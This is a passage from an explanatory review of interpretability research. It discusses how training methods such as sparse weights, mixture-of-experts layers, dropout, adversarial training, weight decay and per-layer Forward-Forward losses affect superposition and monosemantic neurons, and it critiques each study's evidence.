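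With squared error on the four token probabilities, both neurons would have the same loss of ½. But language models aren't trained with squared error. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes can't make language models fully monosemantic.

The example depends on having fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero. The argument is therefore strongest for layers with many more useful features than neurons, which probably includes most layers of real language models.

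### Removing most of the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. The researchers also restricted the activations, though less severely, keeping about a quarter of them at each point. A neuron with few connections can't read a feature that is spread over many coordinates of the residual stream, so training favours more concentrated features.

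They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it when every other component stayed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers found it hard to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. Widening a model without adding non-zero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability.

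These results partly answer the 2023 argument. Gao and colleagues found that sparse weights allow more activations at once before features become polysemantic. Some neurons and channels had a single meaning across all the training data, even though the models were trained with cross-entropy loss. Others did not, and in harder tasks concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might remove this overlap, or that a small amount of superposition might always be useful.

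The circuits that researchers traced in the sparse-weight models build more abstract features from simpler ones in a few steps. In one circuit, an early attention head averages the number of open brackets over the preceding text, and a later head uses the average to decide whether a list is nested. That later feature is more abstract than "this token is a bracket". However, the researchers chose these circuits because they seemed simple, so the circuits don't show whether sparse weights change how abstract features typically are at each depth.

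Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of whole circuits:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write a short rule that describes those places, such as "the previous token is an opening quotation mark".
3. On new text, restore the weight only where the rule holds, then only where it doesn't.

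A rule passes if the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and the second recovers at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that are nearly always true.

About 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from one of the OpenAI models passed reliably. The best comparison is between two other models that share an architecture and were trained on the same stories, where 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to explain, but most non-zero weights still have no reliable short description. These percentages combine weights from all the MLP layers, so they don't show how the pass rate varies with depth.

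### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces one large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token. This gives the layer many more neurons for the same computation per token, and different experts can represent features that occur in different contexts.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found in toy models that neurons were more likely to represent single features when a smaller share of experts was active. They didn't find the abrupt switches between sharing and not sharing that occur in dense toy models.

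In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used sparse probes to look for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code, in 12 language models. A single neuron from an expert usually detected a concept better than a single neuron from a comparable dense model. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion parameters per token, did better than a dense OLMo model that uses seven times as many. Models that activated a smaller share of their experts had the best scores.

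But Herbst and colleagues chose the best layer for each concept and, in MoE models, the best expert. A model with more experts has more neurons to choose from, so its best neuron would tend to score higher even if its typical neuron were no better. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it, which may have made the concepts easier to separate. This selection probably doesn't fully explain the advantage over dense models, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

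Because they used the best layer for each concept, their results don't show how superposition changes with depth. The results also concern neurons inside the experts, not the residual stream that all experts read from and write to, where features may overlap as much as in a dense model.

MoE layers have the smallest downside of the methods here, since developers already use them to improve performance for a given amount of computation. But they need more memory, because every expert has to be available.

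### Dropout and adversarial training

Some common training methods also change superposition, although that isn't their purpose. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step. Bereska et al. applied it to small networks with 16 to 128 neurons that solved the parity tasks described earlier. Increasing dropout lowered accuracy and steadily reduced the number of effective features, by up to half. The losses were largest in the narrowest networks.

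They suggest that the networks kept each feature on several neurons to guard against losing one, which left less room for other features. Features spread over the same neurons can have perpendicular directions, so sharing neurons doesn't by itself use up extra dimensions. But those directions may no longer be perpendicular once dropout removes one of the neurons, so a network that has to tolerate such losses needs some spare dimensions. This would explain why dropout can make neurons more polysemantic, as earlier work found, while reducing superposition.

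How long a network trains can matter too. In a network that learned addition modulo 53, the number of effective features fell sharply when it switched from memorising examples to generalising. Comparisons between training methods could be misleading if the networks are at different stages of training.

Adversarial training had a clearer effect across depth. It trains a network on inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes, and usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bereska et al. applied it to ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, and compared each layer with the same layer after ordinary training. The number of effective features fell by up to 50% in the early layers, stayed about the same in the middle and rose by up to four times in the deep layers. In a network a quarter as wide, the deep layers no longer gained features, and the early layers lost fewer.

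Results from smaller networks also suggest that spare capacity matters. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to 100% when a network had to distinguish two classes, but cut it by up to 60% with ten classes. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. Bereska et al. speculate that in ResNet-18 the low-level patterns in early layers are easy for an attacker to exploit, so the network drops some of them and adds more robust features in later layers. They did not test this explanation or measure how high-level the features were.

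The fourfold rise in effective features also doesn't necessarily mean more superposition. Each SAE had four latents per channel, so it could find at most four effective features per channel. A layer whose count rose fourfold must have started with at most one per channel, which doesn't count as superposition by this measure. Some of the new features may have filled unused dimensions.

### Weight decay and layer width

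Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights. A simplified version of the toy model shows which features this affects first. Suppose one feature has a dimension to itself, importance I and probability p of being active, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its direction has length w, the model rebuilds it at w² times its true strength. With no bias and a penalty of λw², the cost is

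(Ip/3)(1 − w²)² + λw²

The best value of w² is 1 − 3λ/(2Ip), or zero if that is negative. The model therefore drops the feature completely when Ip is at most 1.5λ. With λ = 0.01 and I = 1, it drops any feature that is active on less than 1.5% of inputs.

Weight decay removes rare and unimportant features first. These features also share dimensions most easily, so weight decay could reduce superposition by removing them. If later layers hold rarer features, the same penalty would remove more features there. But a squared penalty doesn't directly favour neurons that each represent a single feature, because rotating all the feature directions together leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

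Width is a more direct control. Widening a layer gives its features more dimensions, while a bottleneck makes them compete for fewer. But a bottleneck at a chosen depth wouldn't necessarily create superposition there. The sorting and reversal transformers in Bereska et al., for example, lost features under compression instead of packing them more tightly. In a transformer, widening one MLP adds neurons at that depth but doesn't widen the residual stream.

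### Losses at every layer

A loss at an intermediate layer trains that layer to support a prediction, such as the class of an image, so the information needed for the prediction has to be available at that depth. If every layer has to predict the breed of a dog, the network will probably represent breeds in earlier layers, which would weaken the hierarchy. Giving early layers simpler targets could strengthen it, but researchers would then have chosen the hierarchy themselves.

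*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hierarchy emerged under a training method that gives every layer the same kind of target. Backpropagation, the usual training method, sends information about the final error back through all the layers. The Forward-Forward approach instead gives each layer its own loss and passes no error signal between layers.

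They attached a three-layer module to the final embeddings (output vectors) of CLIP's image encoder. The module contains a separate small network for each broad category of image, with about 300 categories for ImageNet. Training takes pairs of images and adds their embeddings together. A pair is positive if both images belong to the same category and negative if they don't. For each layer, the method calculates

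G = the average squared activation of the neurons in use

loss = −log σ(G₊ − θ₊) − log σ(θ₋ − G₋)

Here G₊ and G₋ are the values for a positive and a negative pair, θ₊ and θ₋ are fixed thresholds, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is low when positive pairs activate the layer strongly and negative pairs weakly.

#### How the study judged abstraction

Tang and colleagues judged the rise in abstraction by inspecting examples. A first-layer neuron responded to eggnog, a second-layer neuron to chains, padlocks, hooks and other objects that fasten or link things, and a third-layer neuron to pictures with water in the background.

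These examples are weak evidence of rising abstraction. The background neuron covers a large part of the image, but water is also a visual texture, and Fel and colleagues classed similar detectors for grass and sky as simple features. The fastening neuron may partly reflect the broad training categories, which group related objects. The loss also doesn't require later layers to be more abstract, since the second layer could do well just by passing on the first layer's strong responses to positive pairs.

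The study's main score instead measures whether a neuron has a single meaning. A language model captioned the 20 images that activated each neuron most and wrote one sentence explaining what they shared. Two language models then judged whether the explanation fitted each caption, and found that it did in about 83% of cases.

This score is probably too favourable. The researchers selected neurons whose top images had similar CLIP embeddings, then tested each explanation on the images that had produced it. They didn't include images that failed to activate the neuron, so an explanation as vague as "an object is visible" could get a perfect score.

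#### How accuracy compares with ordinary training

Tang and colleagues also trained complete image classifiers with their method. The table shows their accuracy on four standard datasets, along with that of the best earlier Forward-Forward method in the comparison:

| Dataset | Backpropagation | Earlier Forward-Forward method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
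| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 74.9% | 75.8% |
| STL-10 | 91.7% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.9% | 48.7% | 49.9% |

The new method is slightly better than the earlier one, but much worse than backpropagation on everything except digits. On STL-10, it makes almost four times as many errors as backpropagation.

The examples of a hierarchy come from the module attached to CLIP, not from these classifiers. CLIP itself didn't change, so this part of the study is closer to fitting a hierarchical dictionary to an already trained network than to training a network with a clearer hierarchy. A useful control would be a module of the same size trained by backpropagation, with raters who don't know which layer each neuron comes from. The study didn't measure superposition.

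### Can any method organise the overlap by level?

None of these methods has been shown to make features overlap mainly with others at the same level. SoLU, sparse weights and MoE layers can make neurons or weights easier to interpret, and dropout and adversarial training change the number of effective features, but these results don't show which features overlap. Bereska et al. list measuring features across both depth and levels of detail as future work.

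Penalising large weights and narrowing a layer come closest to encouraging a hierarchy of features, because both could make related words overlap more in Prieto and colleagues' experiment. But words at different levels can also be related.

A designer could make features overlap only with others at the same level by reserving a separate set of dimensions for each level. This would require knowing the levels in advance. It would also stop features at different levels from sharing dimensions even when they almost never occur together, which is when sharing causes the least interference. Such a network would probably perform worse than an unrestricted one of the same width.
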